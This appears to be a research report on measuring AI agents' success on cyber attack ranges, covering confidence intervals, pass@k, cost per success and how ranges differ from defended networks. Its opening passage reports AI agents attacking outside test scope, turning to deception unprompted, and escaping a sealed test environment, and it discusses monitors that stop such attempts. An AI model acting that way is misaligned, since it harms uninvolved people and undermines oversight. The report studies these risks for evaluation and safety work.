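A model's belief that it is in a test is not very reassuring either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators should therefore report actions outside the scope of the test alongside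 the success rate, because people need to know about them even when the solve is not counted.

AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm even if models behave unexpectedly. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and tells operators to test their emergency shutdown procedures. Cutting off the internet is only part of the solution. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

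Evaluators also have to decide how to count attempts that a live monitor stops. Anthropic wants a monitor to end the exercise when an agent goes out of scope. If a monitor had ended every Mythos 5 attempt with an unsanctioned action in AISI's tests, it would have stopped about two in ten, as many as the solves in a 2 in 10 result. Counting a stopped attempt as a failure is reasonable if the agent left the range because it had run out of approaches to try. If the monitor mistook a legitimate attack for a forbidden one, the attempt is invalid and the evaluator should replace it. AISI's plan also allows a monitor to block a single action, which could let the attempt continue, but ending the attempt is safer.

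### What an offline range loses

An agent without internet access can't copy a published solution, which removes some false successes. But it may also fail because it lacks a tool or fact that a real attacker could quickly find online, so a 2 in 10 result from an offline range may understate what the same agent could do with internet access.

Builders can put tools and documents inside the range beforehand, but they have to guess what an agent will need. They know the planted path best, so they are likely to supply what it requires and leave out what an unexpected route would need. An offline range also excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people outside the network, unless the builders simulate those people. Real attackers routinely use deception, and the agents in AISI's incident turned to it without being instructed to.

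Anthropic allows exceptions when a test needs the internet, if it and the evaluator can show that they would reliably detect and stop an agent that left its scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in each case, and is building finer network controls to preserve some realism. These restrictions seem justified even if they lower scores. An evaluator can tell readers that a score is probably too low, but an agent with internet access could affect people who never agreed to take part in the test, such as the maintainer of an open-source project. For an offline range, the published result should list the tools and documents the agent had, so that readers can judge whether some of the eight failures came from a missing download.

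## How much ten attempts can tell

After settling which runs count, the evaluator has to allow for luck. With a result of 2 in 10, the true success rate could easily be 10% or 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to about 56%.

### The binomial model

These figures come from the binomial model, which treats every attempt as a toss of the same biased coin. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is

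P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. For 2 in 10, it is 45.

| True rate | Exactly 2 in 10 | 2 or more | 2 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 19% | 26% | 93% |
| 20% | 30% | 62% | 68% |
| 40% | 12% | 95% | 17% |
| 60% | 1% | over 99% | 1% |

An agent with a true success rate of 20% will succeed in exactly two of ten attempts only 30% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 40% will get the same result 12% of the time, so two successes in ten attempts can't rule out a 40% rate.

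The model assumes that the true rate is the same in every attempt, that no attempt affects another, and that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. An evaluator who instead stops at the first success will overestimate the rate on average. If the true rate is 10%, the average reported rate would be about 26%, because an early success ends the test before more failures can be recorded.

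Results can also vary more than the binomial model predicts. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that this often happens in repeated evaluations, especially with agents, so standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. On a range, this could happen if a whole batch of attempts shared a condition such as a slow server. Independent differences between attempts are less of a problem because the model already allows for them. The intervals below are therefore more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

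### Four intervals for the same count

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval excludes any true rate so low that two or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, or so high that two or fewer would. If evaluators calculated such intervals for many batches of attempts, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Method | 95% interval for 2 in 10 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 2.5% to 55.6% |
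| Wilson | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 6.0% to 51.8% |
| Normal formula | −4.8% to 44.8% |

The normal formula is the one in most textbooks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for benchmarks with many questions:

*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

where *r* is the observed rate. For 2 in 10, the lower end is negative, which is impossible. The formula does even worse for 0 in 10, where the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures had proved that the agent can never succeed.

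In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known true rates. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formula for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With ten attempts and a true rate of 20%, they contain it about 89% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide. They disagree with Miller less than their title suggests, because Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions.

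Wilson's method also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the spread from each candidate true rate rather than from the observed one, so its limits stay between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each true rate seems before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 2 successes and 8 failures, it becomes a Beta(3, 9) distribution, with the middle 95% of its probability between 6% and 52%.

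The choice between the three sound methods matters little here, because they all put the upper limit above 50% and leave the reader unsure whether the agent succeeds in 5% of attempts or 50%.

The Bayesian method also gives the probability that the true success rate is above a given threshold. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, imagine a danger threshold of 25% on a benchmark and point out that it would be odd to call 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky. They want evaluators to judge such cases by probability. With a uniform prior, a result of 2 in 10 leaves about a 46% probability that the true rate is above 25%, even though the observed rate is only 20%. The probability is about 91% for the 10% threshold in Gekker and colleagues' example, and about 3% for a threshold of 50%. An evaluator who already had good reason to think the agent weak would start with a different prior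 and get lower probabilities.

### Comparing two counts

Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare two small counts. Suppose one agent solves a range in 2 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10. If the agents were equally capable, the eight successes would fall at random among the twenty attempts, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. This probability is called the *p*-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the *p*-value is below 0.05. By that standard, a score of 2 in 10 differs significantly only from a score of 8 in 10 or higher.

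The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.37 under Fisher's test. This doesn't show that they are equally capable. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, two batches of ten would show a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues also note that Fisher's test is too cautious with small samples. With uniform priors, the Bayesian method gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher true rate. That is fair evidence of an improvement, but its size remains very uncertain.

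To show that two models are about equally capable, an evaluator must choose a margin too small to matter and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. On Doing Life, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Kimi K3.1 Pro in 3 of 10. An extension of Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 26 percentage points in favour of Mythos 5 to 44 in favour of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the true rates could be far apart even though the counts are close. With rates near 20%, each model would need about 120 attempts to bring the interval within 10 points either way, even if their scores were identical.

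Larger gaps can be convincing. UK AISI and CAISI describe Kimi K3 as significantly below the leading US models on The Last Ones. Its 1 in 10 has a *p*-value of about 0.02 against the best result, 7 in 10, and about 0.06 against the 6 in 10. But the best result from several batches is partly due to luck. If four models all had a true success rate of 50%, at least one would score 7 or more out of 10 about 53% of the time. The ExploitBench results support the conclusion more firmly because they come from 41 tasks rather than one.

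### When every attempt fails or succeeds

If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the probability that all ten attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^10. This is 2.5% when *p* is about 31%, so the exact 95% interval for 0 in 10 runs from 0% to 31%. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 6% of tests. So 0 in 10 is poor evidence that a model can't solve a range, particularly if it got most of the way in several attempts.

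Ruling out a dangerous success rate takes many more failures. An agent would have to fail 36 times in a row before the upper limit fell below 10%. At AISI's figure of $85 per full attempt for The Last Ones, those attempts would cost about $3,060.

A perfect score from so few attempts is also imprecise. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 solves in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are compatible with true success rates down to about 74%, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 in 11 with rates down to about 72%. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would still solve the range 12 times in a row about 7% of the time. The difference between 74% and 100% may hardly matter to an attacker, but it matters more to an evaluator who wants to know which of the two models is more reliable, and these attempts are too few to show that.

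### What more attempts buy

Uncertainty shrinks slowly as attempts accumulate. All the results below have an observed rate of 20%.

| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 in 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 4 in 20 | 6% to 44% |
| 10 in 50 | 10% to 34% |
| 20 in 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 in 1,000 | 18% to 23% |

The number of attempts for a margin of error *m* is roughly

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

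If the true rate is near 20%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 62 attempts, and a margin of 5 points requires about 246. At $85 per attempt, that would cost about $5,300 or $21,000. Halving the margin always requires four times as many attempts.

Comparing two models takes more attempts. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 42 attempts per model by the standard approximation, and somewhat more with Fisher's test. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, the evaluator needs nearly 300 per model.

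This kind of planning is called power analysis, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends it for all tests of agents. The study collected 60,000 attempts at a set of software tasks from three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt the researchers used, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a few attempts are enough to pick out a good piece of work, but that ranking different set-ups takes tens of runs. Similarly, ten attempts at a range have a good chance of revealing that a model can solve it at all, but they are a poor basis for ranking models.

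### One range and the next

More attempts at The Last Ones give a more precise success rate for that range but very little information about success on other ranges, because repeating one range can't average out the differences between ranges. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, makes the same distinction for benchmarks, separating benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also allows for the choice of questions. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

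Miller gives the mathematics. Applied to ranges, the variance of an estimated average success rate is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *R*

where *R* is the number of ranges and *K* is the number of attempts at each. *V* is the variance of the true success rates between ranges, and *W* is the average variance of single attempts at the same range. Extra attempts increase *K*, which reduces only the *W* term. Only extra ranges reduce the effect of *V*.

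Miller works through an example where the true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes *V* equal to 1/12 and *W* equal to 1/6. If a model's rates on ranges were spread this way, the standard error of its estimated average would be as follows.

| Ranges | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 32 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 29 points |
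| 10 | 1 | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3 points |

Another 990 attempts at the same range would barely improve the estimate. Spreading the ten attempts over ten ranges would halve the error without using more tokens, though someone would have to build the other nine ranges. The calculation also treats the ranges as a random sample, but builders don't choose them randomly, so the real error could be larger.

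Evidence from other agent tests suggests that both kinds of variation matter. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-tier model five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, because better results on some scenarios largely offset worse results on others. A test on a single range has no other tasks to offset the variation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and set-up finished in some runs but not in others, and the share ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

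Two tests can have the same average score but different kinds of variation. NIST found that models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their answers to a given question were more consistent from run to run than on the fallacy problems, but their success varied more from question to question. An evaluator with time for more tests would therefore gain more from adding new table questions than from repeating the same ones.

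### Pooling results with HiBayES

Evaluators who have results from several ranges can analyse them separately or add them all together. Separate analysis leaves ten attempts for each range, and adding them together hides the differences between ranges. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It treats each range's true rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the results. A simple version is

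log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *μ* + *σ* *z*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the true rate on range *i*, *μ* sets the typical level, *σ* sets how much ranges differ, and *z*ᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every rate between 0% and 100%.

The statistical model then pulls each range's estimate towards the overall average, which is called partial pooling. Suppose an AI model scores 2 in 10 on one range, while its results elsewhere point to a typical rate of 50% and carry as much weight as ten attempts. Combining them amounts to adding 5 successes and 5 failures, which gives 7 in 20, or 35%. If the range had 100 attempts, the same information would move its estimate much less.

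AISI released HiBayES, a software package for such models, in 2025. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests are unreliable. AISI's *HiBayES* describes three trials of the method, including one on GAIA, an agent benchmark on which models solved some tasks every time and others never. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also separate the noise between runs from the differences between tasks, and carry uncertainty up from single runs to whole scenarios.

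*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that those that ignore the data's structure can produce spurious differences between models. On the agent benchmark, hierarchical statistical models gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups of results.

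But with only two ranges, as AISI had in spring 2026, the data contain almost no information about *σ*, so the hierarchical model's estimates depend heavily on the prior. Pooling can also mislead if one range is unlike the rest. An AI model's success on office networks might raise its estimated success rate on Cooling Tower, even if it had no skill with industrial equipment.

### Stopping early with optstop

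Some evaluators have the opposite problem and keep repeating tasks after the answer is clear. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, an AISI tool for deciding during an evaluation when to stop. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to track the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, for each task and for the whole group.

Optstop stops testing a task or group when its interval is narrow enough. By default, the group's 97% interval must be less than 5 percentage points wide. Optstop can also stop when the interval is barely shrinking, since more attempts would add little. Otherwise, the evaluation runs to its planned end. Unlike the evaluator who stops at the first success, optstop stops because an estimate is precise, whatever the result. Pilditch also argues that the group-level Bayesian estimates remain valid under any stopping rule, because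 they depend only on the data and the prior.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings that combined three types of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten repeats, or roughly 2,000 trials. The evaluations ran in full while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened and complete results of the same run. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. For pass-or-fail scores, the type that full solves produce, the reduction in trials was 59% to 84%.

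Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare, because a string of failures can make the estimate look precise before the first success arrives. When estimated success falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether it is narrow enough to stop, so the actual interval must be less than 1 percentage point wide. In a separate simulation with an actual success rate of 0.65%, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without this safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it. However, Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% in that simulation. With the default 1% threshold, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

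The intervals can also be less reliable than stated. In another simulation, where tasks differed moderately in difficulty, 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

Optstop would save nothing on ten attempts at a range. A 97% interval 5 points wide around a rate of 20% takes about 1,200 attempts at one task, so all ten would run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller designs save fewer trials, although cutting even a few long ones can save a lot of money. The tool is more useful on large suites of puzzles, where the savings could pay for more attempts at ranges.

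### How published results show uncertainty

AISI's reports give uncertainty intervals for some results but not others. The May 2026 post on cyber progress gives time horizons with bands for the central 50% and 95% of resampled estimates, but it gives range counts without intervals. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 includes 95% intervals for its ExploitBench scores and capability trend, but not for its range counts. The range counts have the smallest samples of these results, though a reader who knows the count can calculate an interval.

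The bands in AISI's charts for The Last Ones run from the worst attempt to the best, so they are not confidence intervals. As attempts accumulate, these bands can only stay the same or widen, while a confidence interval tends to narrow. In AISI's April chart, Mythos Preview had ten attempts at the full budget and several older models had five beyond 10 million tokens, so the older models' bands would tend to be narrower even if their performance varied just as much. If attempts are alike and independent, a new one has up to an 18% chance of falling outside the band from ten earlier attempts, and up to a 33% chance with five.

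*ORAgentBench* (2026) is more careful with an even smaller sample. It reports standard deviations over only three runs and labels them as descriptions of those runs, not confidence intervals. Reporting a range, as in "2 of 10 attempts (95% interval 3% to 56%)", would take half a line. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics tool for small AI evaluations, describes reporting results without any measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo. It also asks whether people would ignore a well-calculated interval when making a decision, but does not test this.

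## What changes when an attacker can try again

An attacker may need only one success and can often try again with little effort. If an agent's true success rate is 20% and its attempts are independent, five attempts produce at least one success about 67% of the time.

### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators describe repeated attempts with two measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it answers whether the agent can ever do the task, given *k* chances. pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, so it answers whether anyone can rely on the agent. For independent attempts at one task with a true success rate of *p*:

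pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

| True rate | At least 1 success in 5 | At least 1 success in 10 | All 5 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 77% |

The more relevant measure is pass@k for an attacker who needs only one way into a network, and pass^k for a company that wants an agent to handle every case correctly. *τ-bench* (2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where a second try doesn't help the customer who got the wrong answer. METR (2026) notes that in such work, going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

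The two measures can rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success and second on pass^20. For tasks like these, Kimi K3 would be a good choice only for someone who can retry and recognise a success.

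### Estimating pass@k from 2 in 10

The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They were testing Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. From *n* attempts with *c* successes, they estimate pass@k as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

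When two of ten recorded attempts succeeded and *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them include neither success. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

This is higher than the 67% that comes from putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula is biased. Suppose the true rate is 20%, so that pass@5 is 67%. The simpler formula gives 83% for a batch with three successes, which is 16 points too high, and 41% for a batch with one success, which is 26 points too low. Over all possible batches of ten, it averages 59%, while the standard estimator averages the correct 67%.

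Even so, 78% is not necessarily the better figure for this batch. It is too high if the true rate is 20%. The estimator is right only on average, and with ten attempts its result varies widely, giving 50% for 1 success in 10 and 92% for 3 in 10.

It also can't predict results beyond the attempts already made. With ten attempts and *k* = 10, it gives 100% after a single success, which only restates that the agent succeeded at least once. To predict ten further attempts, the evaluator has to account for uncertainty in the true success rate. The chance of at least one success in those attempts is about 23% at the lower end of the exact 95% interval for 2 in 10, and over 99% at the upper end. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian method averages over the possible rates and puts this chance at 88%, or 71% for five further attempts.

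Published scores often use different values of *k*. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier cyber evaluations that used values from 3 to 30. An agent with a true success rate of 5% on a task would have a pass@3 of 14% and a pass@30 of 79%. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing *k* until the score stops rising, and showing that it has. In a joint exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran ten attempts per cyber task and extrapolated to other numbers of attempts (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Extrapolating beyond ten requires an assumption about how true success rates vary between tasks.

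The best settings can also depend on the number of attempts, *k*. Chen and colleagues found that one model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given a single attempt, and at 0.8 when given 100. Temperature controls how varied a model's outputs are, and variety helps when only one of many attempts has to work. A set-up tuned for the average success rate may therefore understate what repeated attempts can achieve.

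### Blind spots and uneven targets

These calculations all assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. That assumption is reasonable for fresh attempts by the same agent at the same range, but it often fails when an evaluator averages success rates over many tasks and puts that average into the formula.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Calculating pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, from this average gives 88%, but calculating it for each group and then averaging gives 75%. For pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, using the overall average gives an underestimate of 0.5%, compared with 8% when the groups are calculated separately. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) also notes that the mean success rate can overstate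 pass@k when tasks differ.

Chance variation in a small batch of attempts at one task makes the simple formula's estimate too low on average, while real differences between tasks make it too high.

The second error can be large. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair security flaws, GPT-6 Astra made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. It succeeded every time on 138, had mixed results on 44 and never succeeded on the other 68. Its average success rate was therefore at least 59.6%, from which the formula would predict a pass@4 of at least 97%, but the actual figure was 72.8%. Claude Opus 5.5's average was within three points of GPT-6 Astra's, but it had mixed results on 66 tasks and reached a pass@4 of 79.2%. Retries helped it more because it failed all four attempts on fewer tasks.

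If a model fails a task however many times it tries, that suggests it lacks something, such as knowledge, that more attempts won't provide. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports that a model's share of solved software problems rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each sample, 250 samples would have solved nearly all of them.

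A result of 2 in 10 on The Last Ones shows that nothing on that range stops the agent every time, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other networks. Suppose one agent succeeds 20% of the time on every network, and another always succeeds on a fifth of networks and never on the rest. With five attempts at a randomly chosen network, the first agent has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second still has a 20% chance.

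This difference matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which victim they get. If the average success rate is 20%, someone who tries once at each of 100 networks would expect 20 successes with either agent. However, it is hard to know whether the average on real networks is anywhere near 20%.

### When a failed attempt changes the target

An attacker can't restore a company's network after a failed attempt, as evaluators do with a range after each attempt. The failure may set off an alarm, lock an account or lead the company to fix the weakness. Wei and colleagues call such targets stateful and allow the attacker only one attempt at each. They contrast these with targets that the attacker can restore or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, where repeated attempts are easy.

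One attempt is probably too strict as a general rule, since many companies won't notice the first failure. A simple calculation covers the cases in between. Suppose each failure has a probability *d* of ending the attacker's access for good, and otherwise leaves the target unchanged. The probability of eventual success, with no limit on attempts, is

*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

An attacker who succeeds on 20% of attempts and is never shut out will eventually succeed. If a tenth of failures end the campaign, the probability of eventual success falls to 71%, and if half do, it falls to 33%. If defenders end the campaign at the first failure, it is 20%, the same as for a single attempt. The probability that a failure ends the campaign, *d*, can matter as much as the success rate, and it can't be estimated from ranges without defenders.

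Earlier attempts can also help later ones, because an agent might learn from a failure or keep a password it found. Wei and colleagues found that retries using information from earlier failures did better than independent retries on a set of puzzles from a high-school competition. The standard estimator doesn't apply to attempts like these, because each one starts from a different position. A persistent attacker's success rate could therefore be higher than the pass@k calculated from independent attempts.

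*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents for authorised security testing, recommends scoring several runs together as one campaign as well as scoring each separately. For the campaign score, evaluators would pool the vulnerabilities found across the runs and remove duplicates. An agent with a moderate score on each run may still be very useful if its runs find different problems. Campaign scoring also allows the target to change between runs, though controlled comparisons still require per-run scores.

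### Cost per success

When failure has no consequence beyond the money spent, money is the main obstacle to trying again. If attempts are also independent, an attacker who pays *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. At $1 per attempt, even a 1% success rate means an expected cost of only about $100 per success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025) argues that evaluators should report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate.

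Irregular gives two results from its own challenges. In one, about misuse of cryptography, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 per attempt, for an expected cost of $224 per success. In the other, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known vulnerability, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 per attempt, for an expected cost of $965 per success. Irregular argues that when the cost is this manageable, evaluators should treat the challenge as practically solved.

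That conclusion may be too strong for the second challenge. One success in 24 attempts would give the 4.16% rate. If so, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between about $190 and $38,000. The success still shows that the model can do the task.

A result of 2 in 10 has the same problem. At $85 per attempt, a 20% success rate implies $425 per success, but the exact interval for the rate gives a range from about $150 to $3,400. Even if the true rate were exactly 20%, $425 would only be an average, and about a third of attackers would spend that much on five attempts without succeeding. An attacker who wanted a 90% chance of at least one success would have to budget for 11 attempts, or $935.

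With no successes, the estimated cost per success is undefined. Irregular therefore wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2. Ten failures at $85 each are weak evidence that an attack is expensive, because at the 95% confidence level they rule out only a cost per success below about $275.

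Irregular says the measure is most useful for attackers with limited resources who go after many targets and face few consequences for failure. It is less useful for a skilled group trying to enter one particular system unnoticed, because a failure may close the route or have legal and political consequences. Such a group cares more about a high chance of success in very few attempts. Prices fall over time, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars, or repeating the tests regularly.

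### Longer attempts or more attempts

An attacker with a fixed budget can pay for a few long attempts or many short ones. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares methods by how quickly each dollar reduces the chance of total failure:

−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

When an attacker can try repeatedly, a cheaper method can give a better chance of at least one success than a more reliable one. For example, an agent might succeed in 20% of attempts with a method that costs $40 per attempt, and in 30% with one that costs $85. If attempts are independent, $680 buys 17 attempts with the $40 method, for a 98% chance of at least one success, or eight with the $85 method, for a 94% chance. An attacker who could try only once would choose the $85 method.

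McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison with real results. They compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each used a tenth as many tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
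| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The ten short attempts did better on every benchmark, but the gain was much larger on the two question-and-answer benchmarks than on the three where the model uses tools. On those three, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was near the top of the tested range, because an attempt needs a certain number of tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and the three newest did worse with ten short attempts on FrontierMath.

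The comparison did not include cyber tasks. A cyber range is probably closer to the tool-using benchmarks, and The Last Ones is an extreme case. Since solving it took at least 30 million tokens, splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts would have produced no solves. Three attempts of about 33 million tokens each might have produced some.

Whether longer attempts or repeated attempts are the better choice can vary even between similar problems. *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI system for proving theorems, compared the two on six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Longer attempts could be cheaper, even after counting the cost of failures, but the trade-off varied by problem.

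Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt succeeded, because they have either gained access or not. This makes pass@k more realistic for cyber attacks than for many other tasks. For a medical question, identifying the correct answer among several attempts can be as hard as answering the question, and if no one can identify it, ten short attempts are worth no more than one long one.

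### "Solved at least once" in Irregular's results

Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra uses both average success and success at least once. The model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges (91%) and nine of the ten long scenarios (90%) at least once, so the two suites are almost level by that measure. Comparing the 91% with the model's 59% average on the long scenarios would mix the two measures, and could make the model look much worse at long attacks than at short tasks.

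The model solved 20 of the 22 short challenges. Irregular reports that its average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion. No attempt failed in the first two categories, so both unsolved challenges must have been in evasion. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 51% on evasion. Evasion is the skill most likely to determine whether an attacker gets a second attempt on a monitored network.

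A count of challenges solved at least once gives equal credit for success in 1, 2 or all 10 of 10 attempts. The count can rise but not fall as evaluators add attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20. Irregular's assessment does not give the number of attempts per challenge, so readers can't infer a typical success rate from its count of 20 out of 22.

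On FrontierCyber, a third suite that uses real products with no planted path, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular does not say whether a single success was enough to count a challenge as solved. The two models' scores can still be usefully compared if both had the same number of attempts. Comparing 86 of 226 with 20 of 22 or 59% would mix differences in difficulty with possible differences in how successes were counted.

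"Attempt" needs a definition, because an agent may be allowed several answers within one run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran each Cybench challenge three times and averaged the results, but the agent could submit up to three answers in each run. If its first answer was wrong and its second was correct, the run counted as a success, and the agent kept everything it had learned between the two answers. For a pass@3 score from three fresh runs, the agent would start over each time.

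## How ranges differ from defended networks

When AISI reported the first full solves of The Last Ones in April 2026, it also named the main differences between its ranges and real networks. The agent starts with access to the network, which is small and weakly protected. Nobody is defending it, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. Most of these differences make success more likely than against a well-run company. Other features of the tests, such as the cap on tokens and the lack of a human partner, make it less likely. Nobody has measured either group of effects precisely, so an evaluator can't assume that they cancel out in a result such as 2 in 10.

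### Features that raise the success rate

Starting inside the network removes the break-in stage of the attack. If an agent gets in from outside with probability *e* and then reaches the objective with probability *m*, it completes the whole attack with probability *e* × *m*. The Last Ones measures only *m*. An agent that solves it 20% of the time, and could get into half of all similar networks from outside, would complete about 10% of attacks on them. This assumes that a foothold the agent gained by breaking in would be as useful as the one the range provides. For an attacker who already has access, such as a dishonest employee, *e* is 1, so starting inside the network does not bias the result.

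The small size of the network could bias the result either way. Jiang and colleagues tested generated networks of different sizes and found that the success rate was about ten percentage points lower in the largest than in the smallest. But the extra machines in their larger networks only gave the agent more to search, whereas a large real network may also contain more routes an attacker could use.

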